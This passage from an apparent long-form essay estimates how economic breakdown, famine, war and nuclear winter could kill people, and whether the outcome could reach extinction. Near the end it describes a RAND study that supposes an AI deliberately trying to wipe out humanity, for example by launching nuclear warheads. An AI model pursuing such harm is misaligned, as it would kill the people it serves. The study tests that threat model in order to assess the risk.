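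Repairs could take much longer if several industries failed together. Engineers restarting a power station need telephones to coordinate with the rest of the grid, the telephone network needs electricity, and both may depend on the same company's servers. People who remember how would then have to restart part of each system in the right order, using batteries and generators.

Some of this shared dependence already exists. In May 2026 the IMF warned that finance, energy and telecommunications relied on the same few software platforms and cloud providers, so a single weakness could affect all of them. It also warned that AI was helping attackers find weaknesses faster than companies could fix them. Asianet Newsable's *IMF warns AI-driven cyber threats could destabilize financial markets* reports that specialised, closed software still gave some protection, though the IMF expected that to erode.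 The IMF also thought that controls that limit an attack's spread could keep a local breach from becoming a general failure.

A single fault in ordinary software can disrupt many industries at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and the outage also disrupted hospitals and banks. Most organisations recovered within days because technicians could repair the machines and staff could use other methods in the meantime.

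Dependence on AI to make decisions seems to have gone much less far. The Straits Times reports from the OECD survey that most firms that have adopted AI haven't reorganised around it. If so, most of them still have people who know how to work without it. A company could lose that knowledge gradually and might notice only during an outage. For now, a failure of AI services alone would probably be expensive and inconvenient. A failure of cloud services, payment networks or electricity would be far more serious.

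The annual loss of GDP would be a poor measure of the danger. If all production in a country stopped for one week, it would lose 1/52 of its annual output, or 1.9%, unless it made some of this up later. That is close to the loss in the IMF's scenario for the United States, but a week with no electricity, water or deliveries would threaten lives in a way that a slump in data-centre construction would not. If half of all production stopped for six months, annual output would fall by 25%, about as much as in the Great Depression.

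### The deepest measured falls

Several countries have had far larger falls in output than those in the IMF and OECD scenarios. US GDP fell by about 26% between 1929 and 1933, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Russia's GDP fell by a little over 40% between 1990 and 1998, according to World Bank data. IMF staff estimate that Venezuela's economy shrank by more than 75% between 2013 and 2021.

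The IMF expects the economies of Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by about 16% in 2026 because of the war with Iran, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*.

| Case | Size of the fall | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment slump, world | 1.1% by 2028 | Forecast output |
| AI investment slump, United States | 1.8% by 2028 | Forecast output |
| AI crash with high energy prices, world | About 1.3% over two years | Forecast output |
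| Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar, 2026 (forecast) | About 16% | Previous year |
| United States, 1929–33 | About 26% | 1929 |
| Russia, 1990–98 | A little over 40% | 1990 |
| Venezuela, 2013–21 | More than 75% | 2013 |

The 26% American fall in the Depression was about 14 times the loss in the IMF's scenario for the United States. The true gap is wider, because the Depression figure is a fall from the starting level, while the IMF's is a shortfall from a forecast that included growth. An AI crash could still be worse than the IMF and OECD scenarios, since few forecasters foresaw the Depression and neither organization claimed that its scenarios were the worst possible. But anyone who expects an AI crash to cause a 26% fall has to explain what would make it so much worse than those scenarios, such as a wave of bank failures that governments failed to stop.

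America's critical systems survived the Depression. Payments came closest to stopping in March 1933, when President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for about a week. People managed with cash, credit from shopkeepers and locally printed notes. Power stations, railways and waterworks kept running. Farmers had too few customers who could pay, so the country had hunger and surplus food at the same time.

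Russia came nearer to an economic collapse. Many companies had no money to pay their workers or suppliers, and by 1998 they made around half of industrial sales by barter. The state had trouble collecting taxes, but most homes still had electricity, heating and water, and the government still controlled the army and the railways. Industry could lose two fifths or more of its customers and still be able to run a power station.

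Venezuela's critical systems failed for a time. In March 2019 a blackout covered most of the country for several days, and many places lost running water because the pumps had no power. Hospitals struggled to keep equipment working. Power cuts continued for years in some regions, but the national grid came back, and the government stayed in control. After one of the deepest economic declines ever measured outside a war, Venezuela did not meet Rodriguez's standard for civilisational collapse, even within its own borders.

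Venezuela's experience is less reassuring about a collapse that affected every country. Venezuelans could buy imported food, receive money from relatives abroad and leave, as more than 7 million of them did. If output fell by three quarters everywhere at once, no country with a healthy economy would be left to supply spare parts, send money or take in refugees.

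## How many people economic and industrial breakdown would kill

In 1979 the American researcher Harvey Brenner told a committee of the US Congress that when unemployment rises by one percentage point, total deaths rise by about 2%. Some people who worry about AI and jobs have applied his figure to the whole world and concluded that several years of unemployment above 30% could kill 100 million people.

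About 60 million people die each year, and around 5% of the world's workforce is unemployed. If unemployment rose to 30%, an increase of 25 percentage points, Brenner's figure of 2% more deaths per point would imply 50% more deaths, or 30 million a year. The extra deaths would pass 100 million, or 1.25% of humanity, in the fourth year. So even if Brenner was right, unemployment alone would not come close to causing extinction. Most later research suggests that his figure is wrong.

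### Unemployment and death rates

Brenner compared yearly figures for a whole country over several decades, during which smoking, diets, medicine and pensions were also changing. If unemployment happened to peak just before a generation of heavy smokers began to have heart attacks, the heart attacks would appear to result from the lost jobs. The economist Christopher Ruhm reports in *Health Effects of Economic Crises* (2015) that when researchers tried to correct such faults, their results depended on which countries, years and measures of health they chose.

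Most researchers now use a method that Ruhm helped to establish, which compares regions of the same country. In simplified form:

ln(*M*) = state + year + *b* × *U* + other factors

*M* is the death rate in one state in one year, and *U* is the unemployment rate. The state term accounts for lasting differences between states, such as different habits in Nevada and Utah. The year term accounts for changes that affect the whole country, such as a new heart drug. The number *b* measures how a state's death rate changes, relative to the rest of the country, when its unemployment rate rises. Suppose deaths fall by 1% in a state with steady unemployment and by 2.5% in a state where unemployment has risen by 3 points. The extra fall of 1.5%, divided by 3, is 0.5% per point of unemployment.

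Ruhm found that total deaths in American states between 1972 and 1991 fell by 0.5% for each percentage point rise in unemployment. At the number of deaths in 2006, that is about 12,000 fewer American deaths a year per point, whereas Brenner's work implied about 40,000 more. Road deaths fell by 3% per point, while suicides rose by 1.3%. In *Deaths Rise in Good Economic Times*, Gerdtham and Ruhm (2006) found a similar fall of 0.4% in total deaths across 23 industrialised countries. The effect has since weakened in the United States, and in Ruhm's data up to 2010 total deaths had become largely unrelated to unemployment.

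*Lives versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) compared 741 local areas and estimated that a rise in unemployment as large as America's in the Great Recession of 2007–09, 4.6 percentage points, cut the annual death rate by 2.3% for at least ten years. About three quarters of the averted deaths were among people over 65, few of whom had jobs. Cleaner air could explain between a fifth and all of the fall. Finkelstein and colleagues surveyed about 300 experts, half of whom had expected the recession to increase mortality.

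Losing a job can still be dangerous for the person who loses it. Halliday's *Are Recessions Bad for Your Health?* followed individuals between 1984 and 1993 and found that a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment increased working-age men's risk of dying within a year by 6%, or about 24 deaths per 100,000. It found no such effect for women or the elderly. A recession could therefore harm some workers while older people benefit from less traffic and smoke. But Finkelstein and colleagues found similar percentage falls in mortality at every age, so this doesn't fully settle the disagreement.

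Even the Great Depression brought no surge in deaths. American life expectancy rose from 57.1 years in 1929 to 63.3 in 1932, according to a calculation by Tapia Granados and Diez Roux reported in the University Record's *Study*. Their paper, *Life and death during the Great Depression* (2009), found that suicides rose but accounted for less than 2% of deaths. It may give the Depression too much credit for the improvement. *Race and life expectancy in the United States in the Great Depression* (Bruckner, Ima and colleagues, 2018) projected the 1900–29 trend forward and found that the gains were within the expected range, except among nonwhite Americans. A study of 114 cities linked bank closures to more suicides and fewer road deaths, but not to changes in any other cause of death, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Great depression did not significantly improve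 life expectancy in the USA* (2011).

Mass unemployment caused by AI may not be equally harmless. Comparisons between regions miss any harm that affects the whole country, and they mostly cover temporary downturns in places where shops, hospitals and welfare offices stayed open. Finkelstein and colleagues also cite a study of almost three dozen countries over 200 years in which small recessions reduced mortality but large ones increased it.

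The other reason is that people seem to live longer in a recession largely because factories and traffic slow down, which makes the air cleaner. If AI took people's jobs while production grew, as in the machine economy, unemployment would still harm them but the air would not get cleaner.

### Russia's mortality crisis

Ruhm treats Russia as an important exception to the pattern. He cites figures from the economists Elizabeth Brainerd and David Cutler showing that life expectancy there fell by 6.6 years for men and 3.3 for women between 1989 and 1994. Brainerd and Cutler attribute much of the decline to heavier drinking, as alcohol became cheaper, and to stress about a bleak future, though their evidence for stress is mostly indirect. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol may have delayed some of these deaths by keeping heavy drinkers alive in the late 1980s.

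Unemployment was a poor predictor of deaths in Russia. It was only about 8% in 1994, because many firms kept their workers without paying them. By Brenner's rule, a rise in unemployment from zero to 8% would have increased deaths by 16%, but the death rate rose by almost 50%.

Prices and policy seem to have mattered more. When Iceland's banks failed in 2008, imported alcohol and tobacco became much more expensive, and Icelanders drank and smoked less. Life expectancy in Poland and the Czech Republic was rising again within a few years of the end of communism, despite deep recessions in both countries.

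Tamara Men and colleagues estimated in the *British Medical Journal* in 2003 that Russia had 2.5 to 3 million excess adult deaths between 1992 and 2001, up to 2% of its population of 148 million. The same proportion of today's world population would be about 135 to 160 million. A death toll of 100 million is therefore conceivable, but it would require a social breakdown like Russia's in every country, and unemployment alone would not be enough to predict it.

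### Famine when food is available

In rich countries, people who lose their wages can usually still eat. The economist Amartya Sen explained in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) why this is not true everywhere. He used the word "entitlements" for the food and other goods that a person can legally obtain. People may grow food, buy it with wages or savings, trade something else for it, or receive it from the state. A person starves when these sources together provide too little, even if there is plenty of food nearby.

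Sen's main case was Bengal, then part of British India, where 2 to 3 million people died in the famine of 1943 and the epidemics that followed. By his calculation, the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But military spending had raised incomes in Calcutta, traders were hoarding, and Japan's conquest of Burma had stopped rice imports from there. The wholesale price of rice rose from about 13.5 rupees per maund (37 kg) in December 1942 to 37 rupees in August 1943.

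Rural wages lagged far behind prices. If a farm labourer's wage rose by 30% over those eight months (an invented figure), he could then buy 1.3/2.74, or about 47%, of the rice he had bought before. Labourers, fishermen and village craftsmen died in the greatest numbers. Customers stopped paying for haircuts and pottery just as barbers and potters needed more money for food. Many industrial workers in Calcutta survived because the government and their employers sold them cheap rice.

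Other scholars think Sen underestimated the shortage. Peter Bowbrick argued that the harvest figures were unreliable and the shortfall was much larger than they indicated. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda agrees that food was short and blames the wartime authorities for not bringing in more. The remedy depends on how short food is. Giving cash to the hungry will save them if there is enough food, but if there is too little, cash raises prices further and governments also have to ration or import food.

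If people lost their wages to AI, paying for their food would usually be enough to prevent famine at first. If 2 billion people could no longer afford food and a basic diet cost $1 a day, feeding them would cost $730 billion a year, less than 1% of world output. A famine under those conditions would result from a failure of government or a decision by those in power not to help.

Poor countries would be in more danger than rich ones because many of their households spend most of their income on food. These countries might also lose export earnings to automated factories abroad, which would leave them without the tax revenue to pay for relief or the foreign currency to import grain.

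### Cuba and North Korea

Cuba and North Korea relied on cheap Soviet oil and other supplies until the Soviet Union collapsed. Cuba's total imports fell by about three quarters between 1989 and 1993, and by 1993 North Korea's imports from Russia were about a tenth of their earlier level. Both countries' industrialised farms lost tractor fuel, fertiliser and spare parts almost at once.

Manuel Franco and colleagues reported in 2007 that Cubans' average food intake had fallen from about 2,900 kilocalories a day in 1988 to under 1,900 in 1993. More than 50,000 people developed damage to their eyes or nerves, partly because their diet lacked vitamins. Yet the country had no mass starvation, and infant mortality stayed at around 10 deaths per 1,000 births.

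North Korea had one of the worst famines of the late twentieth century. Daniel Goodkind and Loraine West estimated in 2001 that it killed between 600,000 and 1 million people, or about 3% to 5% of the population. Other estimates range from about 240,000 to more than 3 million, because the government published few reliable figures.

The two governments responded very differently. Cuba kept rationing food to everyone and gave extra to children and pregnant women. It turned most state farms into cooperatives, let farmers sell surplus food at market, and encouraged people to plant gardens in the cities. Farmers trained oxen to replace tractors. Dollars from tourists and relatives abroad paid for imported food.

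North Korea's leaders told people to eat two meals a day. In 1994 they reduced or stopped grain deliveries to the industrial north-east, whose workers had no farmland, and they restricted travel and private trade. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland, in *Famine in North Korea* (2007), argue that the government could have prevented most of the famine deaths by importing more food. Instead it cut its commercial purchases when foreign aid arrived.

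Politics explains only part of the difference. Cuba can grow crops all year, while North Korea has long winters, little flat land and irrigation that relies on electric pumps. Floods also destroyed North Korean crops and grain stores in 1995 and 1996. But Cuba's experience shows that a country can lose most of its imported fuel and fertiliser without losing a large part of its population.

If famine killed 3% to 5% of the world's population, 240 to 400 million people would die. A worldwide collapse could be worse than the famine in either country, because both could still get food from abroad.

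### Crop yields without industry

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated what would happen to harvests if power grids failed worldwide, shutting down industry. The causes they consider include cyberattacks, solar storms, high-altitude nuclear explosions and an extreme pandemic. They studied corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which by their figures supply 57% of the calories people eat.

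The researchers divided the world's farmland into squares about 9 km across at the equator. For each crop, they fitted a statistical model that relates today's yields to nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, and allows for climate and soil. They then reduced these inputs to what would be available after a collapse and calculated the new yields. The model uses the logarithm of yield, so the effects of separate losses multiply. If losing irrigation alone would cut a field's yield by 40% and losing machinery alone would cut it by 20%, losing both would leave 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, of the usual crop.

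In the first year, farmers use leftover supplies. They have enough diesel to run farm machinery for about a year, but only around a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticide, and no powered irrigation. From the second year, they have only draft cattle, their manure, and whatever water they can bring to the fields without engines.

| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss from the second year |
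|---|---|---|
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

The losses are greatest where farming is most industrial. North America and Oceania lose almost 48% from the second year, Europe and South America about 44%, and parts of Central Europe up to 75%. Africa loses only about 26% on average, because many of its farmers use few industrial inputs now. (They also harvest less to begin with, and some African countries rely heavily on imported grain.)

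These figures are probably too low. Moersdorf and colleagues had no suitable data on seed supplies or crop varieties, though most American and European corn grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy every year. Their model also predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, a result the researchers find surprising and that may reflect faulty data. An earlier estimate, based on published research on preindustrial yields, was a 60% loss.

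The model also assumes that farmers can get hand tools and working animals. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* assumes one animal for every 5 hectares, so the world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would need about 300 million animals. The world has well over a billion cattle, but few have ever pulled a plough, and few farmers in rich countries own a plough that an ox could pull.

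*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (2025), by Moersdorf's co-author Florian Jehn and colleagues, modelled trade as well as harvests. It found that most countries would lose between a quarter and a half of their food imports after a global loss of infrastructure. Countries that grow little of their own food could therefore face famine even if the world as a whole had enough.

### How many people the harvest could feed

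A rough calculation can turn these yield losses into numbers of people. Emily Cassidy and colleagues' 2013 totals for the world's main crops work out at about 4,200 kcal of crops per person per day. Mike Berners-Lee and colleagues, who counted more crops, put it at nearly 6,000 in 2018. The calculation below uses 5,000. It also assumes that each person needs 2,100 kcal a day, the figure aid agencies use to plan emergency rations. If *L* is the share of yields lost and *s* is the share of the harvest's calories that people end up eating, then:

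people fed = 8 billion × 5,000 × (1 − *L*) × *s* / 2,100

The three values of *s* given here are assumptions. *s* is now roughly a half, because farmers feed much of the crop to animals, factories turn some into fuel, and people waste some of the rest. If people slaughtered most of their livestock and ate the grain themselves, *s* might rise to three quarters, with the rest kept for seed or lost to spoilage. If lorries and trains stopped and food rotted where it grew, *s* might fall to a quarter.

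| Yield loss | People eat 75% of the harvest | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 7.9 billion | 5.2 billion | 2.6 billion |
| 60% | 5.7 billion | 3.8 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 75% | 3.6 billion | 2.4 billion | 1.2 billion |

The top row is close to the model's average loss for the four crops from the second year. The middle row is based on the older estimate of preindustrial yields. The bottom row is for a case in which every region does as badly as the worst parts of Central Europe.

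If the harvest fell by 45%, the world could still feed nearly everyone, provided people changed their diets and food could still be moved. With the same harvest but broken transport, it could feed only a third of people. Transport matters as much as the harvest because more than half of humanity lives in towns and cities. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport survives, which is more plausible in the first year, when there is still fuel, than in the fifth.

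Stored food would delay the deaths. If yields fell by 60% and people ate three quarters of the harvest, about 2.3 billion people would have no food from that harvest. A stock equal to six months of food for everyone alive today could feed those 2.3 billion people for about 21 months. Farmers could use that time to train animals, save seed and plant more land. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines the opposite disaster, in which farming fails but factories survive. In that scenario, America's large food stocks would give industry time to produce alternative foods. Producing them would be much harder if industry had failed.

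The table also assumes that some people get a full ration and the rest get nothing, which is simpler than what happens in real shortages. Cubans survived for a time on less than 2,100 kcal a day, which suggests that strict rationing could keep more people alive than the table allows. But people who plough and harvest by hand need more food than office workers, and an equal share of a very small harvest could leave everybody too weak to work.

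People would die from a lack of medicine and clean water as well as from hunger. More than 30 million people take drugs that keep HIV under control, and several million others depend on insulin or dialysis. Without water treatment, cholera and typhoid would spread through crowded cities. Death rates could return to those of preindustrial societies, where many children died before five and life expectancy was often around 30. Populations with such death rates still lasted for thousands of years, because women had more children than they do today.

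### The range of deaths

The figures below apply each of these mechanisms to a world of 8 billion people. They overlap, so they can't be added together, and none is a forecast.

| What happens everywhere | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Recession, with welfare and public services still working | Few extra deaths, or fewer than usual |
| A mortality crisis like Russia's | 135–160 million over ten years |
| A famine like North Korea's | 240–400 million |
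| Farms lose industrial inputs, but diets change and food still moves | 0.1–4.4 billion |
| Farms lose industrial inputs, and most of the harvest never reaches people | 5.4–6.8 billion |

Even the largest of these death tolls, which would be by far the worst in history, would leave 1.2 billion people alive. More pessimistic assumptions lower the number of survivors, but not to near zero. If crop yields fell by 95% and people ate only a quarter of what was harvested, that food would still feed about 240 million people.

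Each mechanism also leaves a different group of people less exposed. People who buy their food starve when they lose their wages, but farmers who eat their own crops don't. When fuel runs short, city shops empty, while villages that can't send their grain away have more to eat. A lack of fertiliser ruins harvests on the most productive land but does little to fields that never received any. Many of the subsistence farmers on whom Rodriguez bases her case for survival belong to all three groups.

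## Whether collapse would lead to war, and what war would add

The death tolls so far don't include deaths from war. War could kill people whom hunger would spare, including farmers who need no wages, fuel or fertiliser. But economic collapse doesn't always lead to war, and most wars kill only a small share of the people they affect. Civil wars are common enough for economists to study their link to economic collapse statistically, but great powers fight one another so rarely that the evidence on those wars comes mostly from history.

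### Lost income and civil war

Countries with civil wars tend to be poor, but that doesn't prove that poverty causes the wars. Fighting ruins economies, investors leave when they expect fighting, and bad government may cause both poverty and war. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, avoided this problem by looking at income changes caused by rainfall, which wars can't affect. They studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. Most farmers there depended on rain, so a dry year reduced national income.

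The method compares two effects of the same change in rainfall:

effect of growth on conflict = effect of rainfall on conflict / effect of rainfall on growth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drop in rainfall reduces growth by 1 percentage point on average and makes conflict 2.4 percentage points more likely. Each lost point of growth then raises the chance of conflict by 2.4 points. The method works only if rain affects conflict solely through the economy. Floods that stopped armies from moving, for example, would distort the result.

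Miguel and colleagues counted a civil conflict wherever fighting between a government and an armed group killed at least 25 people in a year. Counting each country once per year, 27% of cases met that standard. A 5-percentage-point drop in economic growth raised the chance of conflict the following year by more than 12 percentage points. To their surprise, the effect was about the same in richer and more democratic African countries.

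They suggest that young men with no work have less to lose by joining a militia, and that a poor government has too few soldiers and roads to stop them. Both explanations could be true. Mass unemployment caused by AI could have both effects if it also reduced tax revenue.

In 2011, the economist Antonio Ciccone argued that the rainfall result came from unusually high rainfall two years before a conflict, not from low rainfall just before one. He found no link between rainfall and conflict in newer data.

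Other researchers have studied whether economic shocks cause conflict by using the world prices of exports such as coffee and copper, which most exporting countries are too small to influence. In *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi and Blattman (2014) found that price shocks, even large ones in countries already at high risk, had no effect on whether new conflicts began. Rising prices did seem to make existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly. In a 2011 working paper, they argued that errors and publication bias had probably distorted earlier research. Publication bias arises when journals prefer striking results, so studies that find no effect stay unpublished.

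Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, reused Bazzi and Blattman's data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. To measure a country's price shock, Bazzi and Blattman weighted each export by its share of recent trade, whereas Ciccone kept the shares fixed.

The choice matters because unrest can change what a country exports before a war begins, and an index based on recent trade can then hide most of a price shock. If a country normally earns half its export income from coffee, and the coffee price falls by 40% while other prices stay the same, its price index with fixed weights falls by about 23%. If unrest has already driven farmers off their land and reduced coffee's share to a tenth, an index based on recent trade falls by only 5%.

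With fixed weights, Ciccone found that higher crop prices made civil war less likely. A typical rise (one standard deviation) cut the chance of a war starting by about 30%, which would lower a yearly risk of 2% to 1.4%. He counted only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a calendar year, so the effect isn't limited to small conflicts.

The evidence therefore favours a link between economic shocks and civil war in poor countries where many people farm, but it is a much weaker guide to rich countries. Miguel writes in NBER's *Economic Shocks, Weather, and Civil War* that the link between rainfall and war is weaker in regions that rely less on rain-fed farming. Venezuela lost more than three quarters of its output without a civil war. Even where the link holds, civil wars have killed far too few people to threaten the species. Ciccone puts the toll since 1945 in the tens of millions, including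 deaths from famine and disease. Eighty million deaths would be 1% of the people alive today.

### From the Great Depression to the Second World War

The Great Depression is the usual example of an economic collapse that led to a world war. The Nazi party won 2.6% of the German vote in 1928, before the Depression, and 37% in July 1932, when around 6 million Germans were registered as unemployed.

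Gary King and colleagues found in 2008 that the Nazis gained most among the working poor, such as shopkeepers and small farmers, who had lost income but were in less danger of unemployment. People who had lost their jobs, or were likely to, tended to turn to the Communists instead.

Government policy and local prejudice also affected the vote. In 2021, Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues compared about a thousand districts and found that the Nazis did better where spending cuts and tax rises had been harsher. Sebastian Doerr and colleagues studied the 1931 failure of Danatbank, a large bank with a Jewish chairman. Nazi support rose more in the cities that depended most on the bank, especially those with a history of antisemitism.

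Other countries suffered just as much and stayed democratic. American output fell by about a quarter, and voters elected Franklin Roosevelt. Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke studied elections in 28 countries between the wars and found that long slumps helped the far right most in countries that had lost the First World War. The effect was also larger where democracy was new or extremist parties already had seats in parliament.

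Hitler needed more than votes to become chancellor. His party's share of the vote fell to 33% in November 1932, and President Hindenburg appointed him two months later on the advice of conservative politicians who expected to control him. Hitler then spent six years rearming Germany, and other governments let him take Austria and much of Czechoslovakia without a fight. By the time he invaded Poland in 1939, Germany had nearly full employment.

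The Depression made the Second World War more likely, but not inevitable. Hitler had wanted to conquer land in the east since the 1920s, and the slump helped put him in a position to try. An economic collapse may also delay a war by leaving governments unable to afford one. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that governments are more willing to fight when their finances and confidence are improving.

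### How AI could change the motives for war

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe several ways competition over AI could lead to war between the United States and China. Their main concern is a sudden shift in power. If one country were about to build AI far more capable than people, its rival might attack before the AI was finished.

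The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why such a shift can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. The rising country can promise to treat its rival well later, but nobody can force it to keep the promise. In a simplified version of his argument, *p*₁ is the declining country's chance of winning a war today, and *p*₂ is its chance after the rival has grown stronger. The combined cost of the war to both sides is *c*, as a share of the value of whatever they are fighting over. If the rival can't offer enough now to make up for the shift, the declining country does better by attacking when:

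*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *c*

If a state's chance of winning would fall from 60% to 20%, attacking before the fall makes sense as long as *c*, the war's cost as a share of what is at stake, is below 40%. A nuclear war would cost both sides more than almost anything they could win, so *c* would be above 1 and no shift in power could be large enough to justify an attack.

AI could change this calculation if leaders believed that falling behind would mean losing their independence. They might also believe that AI could find hidden submarines and missile launchers, so that one side could destroy the other's weapons before they were used. Rendall and colleagues report both fears and cite Fearon's view that countermeasures would defeat such attempts. But they note that even a mistaken fear could make leaders quicker to launch in a crisis.

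War could also break out because neither side would know which was stronger. Spies and satellites can count missiles, but nobody has a reliable way to measure how much an AI system adds to an army. Suppose each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and that fighting would do each of them damage worth 10% of the prize. Each would then refuse any settlement that gave it less than 60% of the prize, so no division could satisfy both.

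Leaders might also have less time to think. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis ends after 31 hours. They quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations and believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that governments would start a war over AI. Many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous. Fighting is more likely over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. In its summary of *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article by its researchers, RAND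 similarly says that AI could lead to war but that people need not worry much about it.

Countries might also compete for the energy and minerals that AI needs. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 partly because an American embargo had cut off their oil, and they wanted to act while they still had reserves. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity and that their consumption would more than double by 2030. China refines most of the world's rare-earth metals, and it restricted exports of several of them in 2025.

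A great power can usually buy minerals for much less than conquering a mine would cost, so local wars are more likely than great-power wars over mines. Ciccone cites a review of natural experiments in which higher prices for oil, gas and minerals mined by hand increased the risk of conflict, while higher crop prices reduced it. One reason may be that armed groups can seize and sell minerals and oil, whereas higher crop prices mostly create farm work.

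AI could instead make the world so rich that governments have less to fight about. Rendall and colleagues accept that growth could ease tensions, and that AI could help countries monitor arms control agreements. A country whose output doubles every few years may gain more by waiting than by seizing territory. But AI can't make every country the most powerful, and leaders may fear a rival's growth even while their own people get richer.

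Most of these dangers come from AI that works very well. If investors lost their money because AI disappointed them, governments would have less reason to fear a rival's superintelligence. A collapse would be most likely to lead to a great-power war if it ruined some countries while others pulled ahead, because leaders of the ruined countries might think this was their last chance to use their weapons.

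### How many people a nuclear war could kill

The Second World War killed between 70 and 85 million people, about 3% of the world's population. The same share today would be 240 million. A large nuclear war could kill many more, mostly through hunger in countries that no bomb had hit.

Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where rain could not wash it out. The soot would block sunlight and cool the Earth for years, an effect known as nuclear winter. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the effect on food in *Nature Food* in 2022, using models of the climate, the main crops and sea fishing. The table gives four of their six scenarios.

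| Soot | War | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 250 weapons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 500 weapons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | United States, Russia and allies, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

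In the worst case, the world's crops would yield about 90% fewer calories three or four years after the war. The formula in the previous section suggests that such a harvest could feed 1.4 billion people if they ate three quarters of it. Xia's model also leaves about a billion or more people alive.

Several of the model's assumptions make the famine worse. In the model, countries stop trading food, so a surplus in one can't help another. Farmers keep planting the same crops in the same places, although hardier crops would do better in the cold. People do eat some of the grain that now feeds animals. Morgan Rivers, David Denkenberger and colleagues found in 2024 that continued trade, relocated crops and new foods such as seaweed could prevent much of the starvation, if governments organised them quickly.

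Other assumptions make the modelled famine milder. Xia and colleagues didn't model shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would be severe if an economic collapse came first. Losing industrial inputs could halve the harvest, and a nuclear winter could then remove 90% of what was left. That would leave 5% of today's harvest, enough for about 480 million people if they ate half of it. People would also have eaten much of the stored food by then.

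The size of the famine also depends on how much soot would rise too high for rain to remove, which scientists dispute. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. In their simulation, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove, so the climate cooled very little. Alan Robock and colleagues replied that the simulated fire was in a suburb with too little to burn. In 2020, a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the cooling depended largely on how much fuel each area contained, so fires in dense cities could cause lasting cold while fires in sparse suburbs might not.

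More recent work has not settled the dispute. In 2025, the US National Academies reported large gaps in knowledge at every step, from the fires to the effect on food. The same year, Yuning Shi and colleagues at Penn State estimated that world maize production would fall by 7% after the smallest war they considered and by 80% after the largest. Damage to the ozone layer could increase the larger loss to 87%, and recovery would take 7 to 12 years.

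### Countries that could still feed themselves

The cooling would be milder in much of the Southern Hemisphere, because the oceans there store heat and most of the likely targets are in the north. In Xia's worst case, Australia could still feed its population, mostly on wheat. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 38 island countries as refuges in *Risk Analysis*. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu looked the most promising.

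New Zealand has a particularly large food surplus. Wilson and colleagues calculated in 2023 that the food it exports contains 3.9 times the energy its population eats. If a severe nuclear winter cut production by 61%, the food now exported would still supply about 1.5 times what New Zealanders need.

Growing and moving that food would be harder without imports. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022, so it buys all its petrol and most of its diesel abroad, and its farmers also depend on foreign machinery and fertiliser. Australia hosts American military facilities that an enemy might attack, and both countries could face large numbers of refugees.

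These problems could kill most of the people on the islands without killing them all. If only 1% of New Zealanders survived, there would still be about 50,000 of them, at least 50 times Rodriguez's minimum viable population. To kill the rest, an enemy would have to go after them deliberately, and a country that had just lost its cities would have neither the means nor much reason to do so.

### RAND's study of three routes to extinction

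In 2025 a team at RAND examined whether AI could deliberately kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. Vermeer, a physical scientist, then tried to disprove this with an engineer and a mathematician.

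They looked first at nuclear weapons, and concluded that even an AI able to launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably fail to cause human extinction. Burning the areas with the most fuel would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

This conclusion applies to today's weapons. The world had more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, and automated factories could one day build far more, although a collapsed economy could not.

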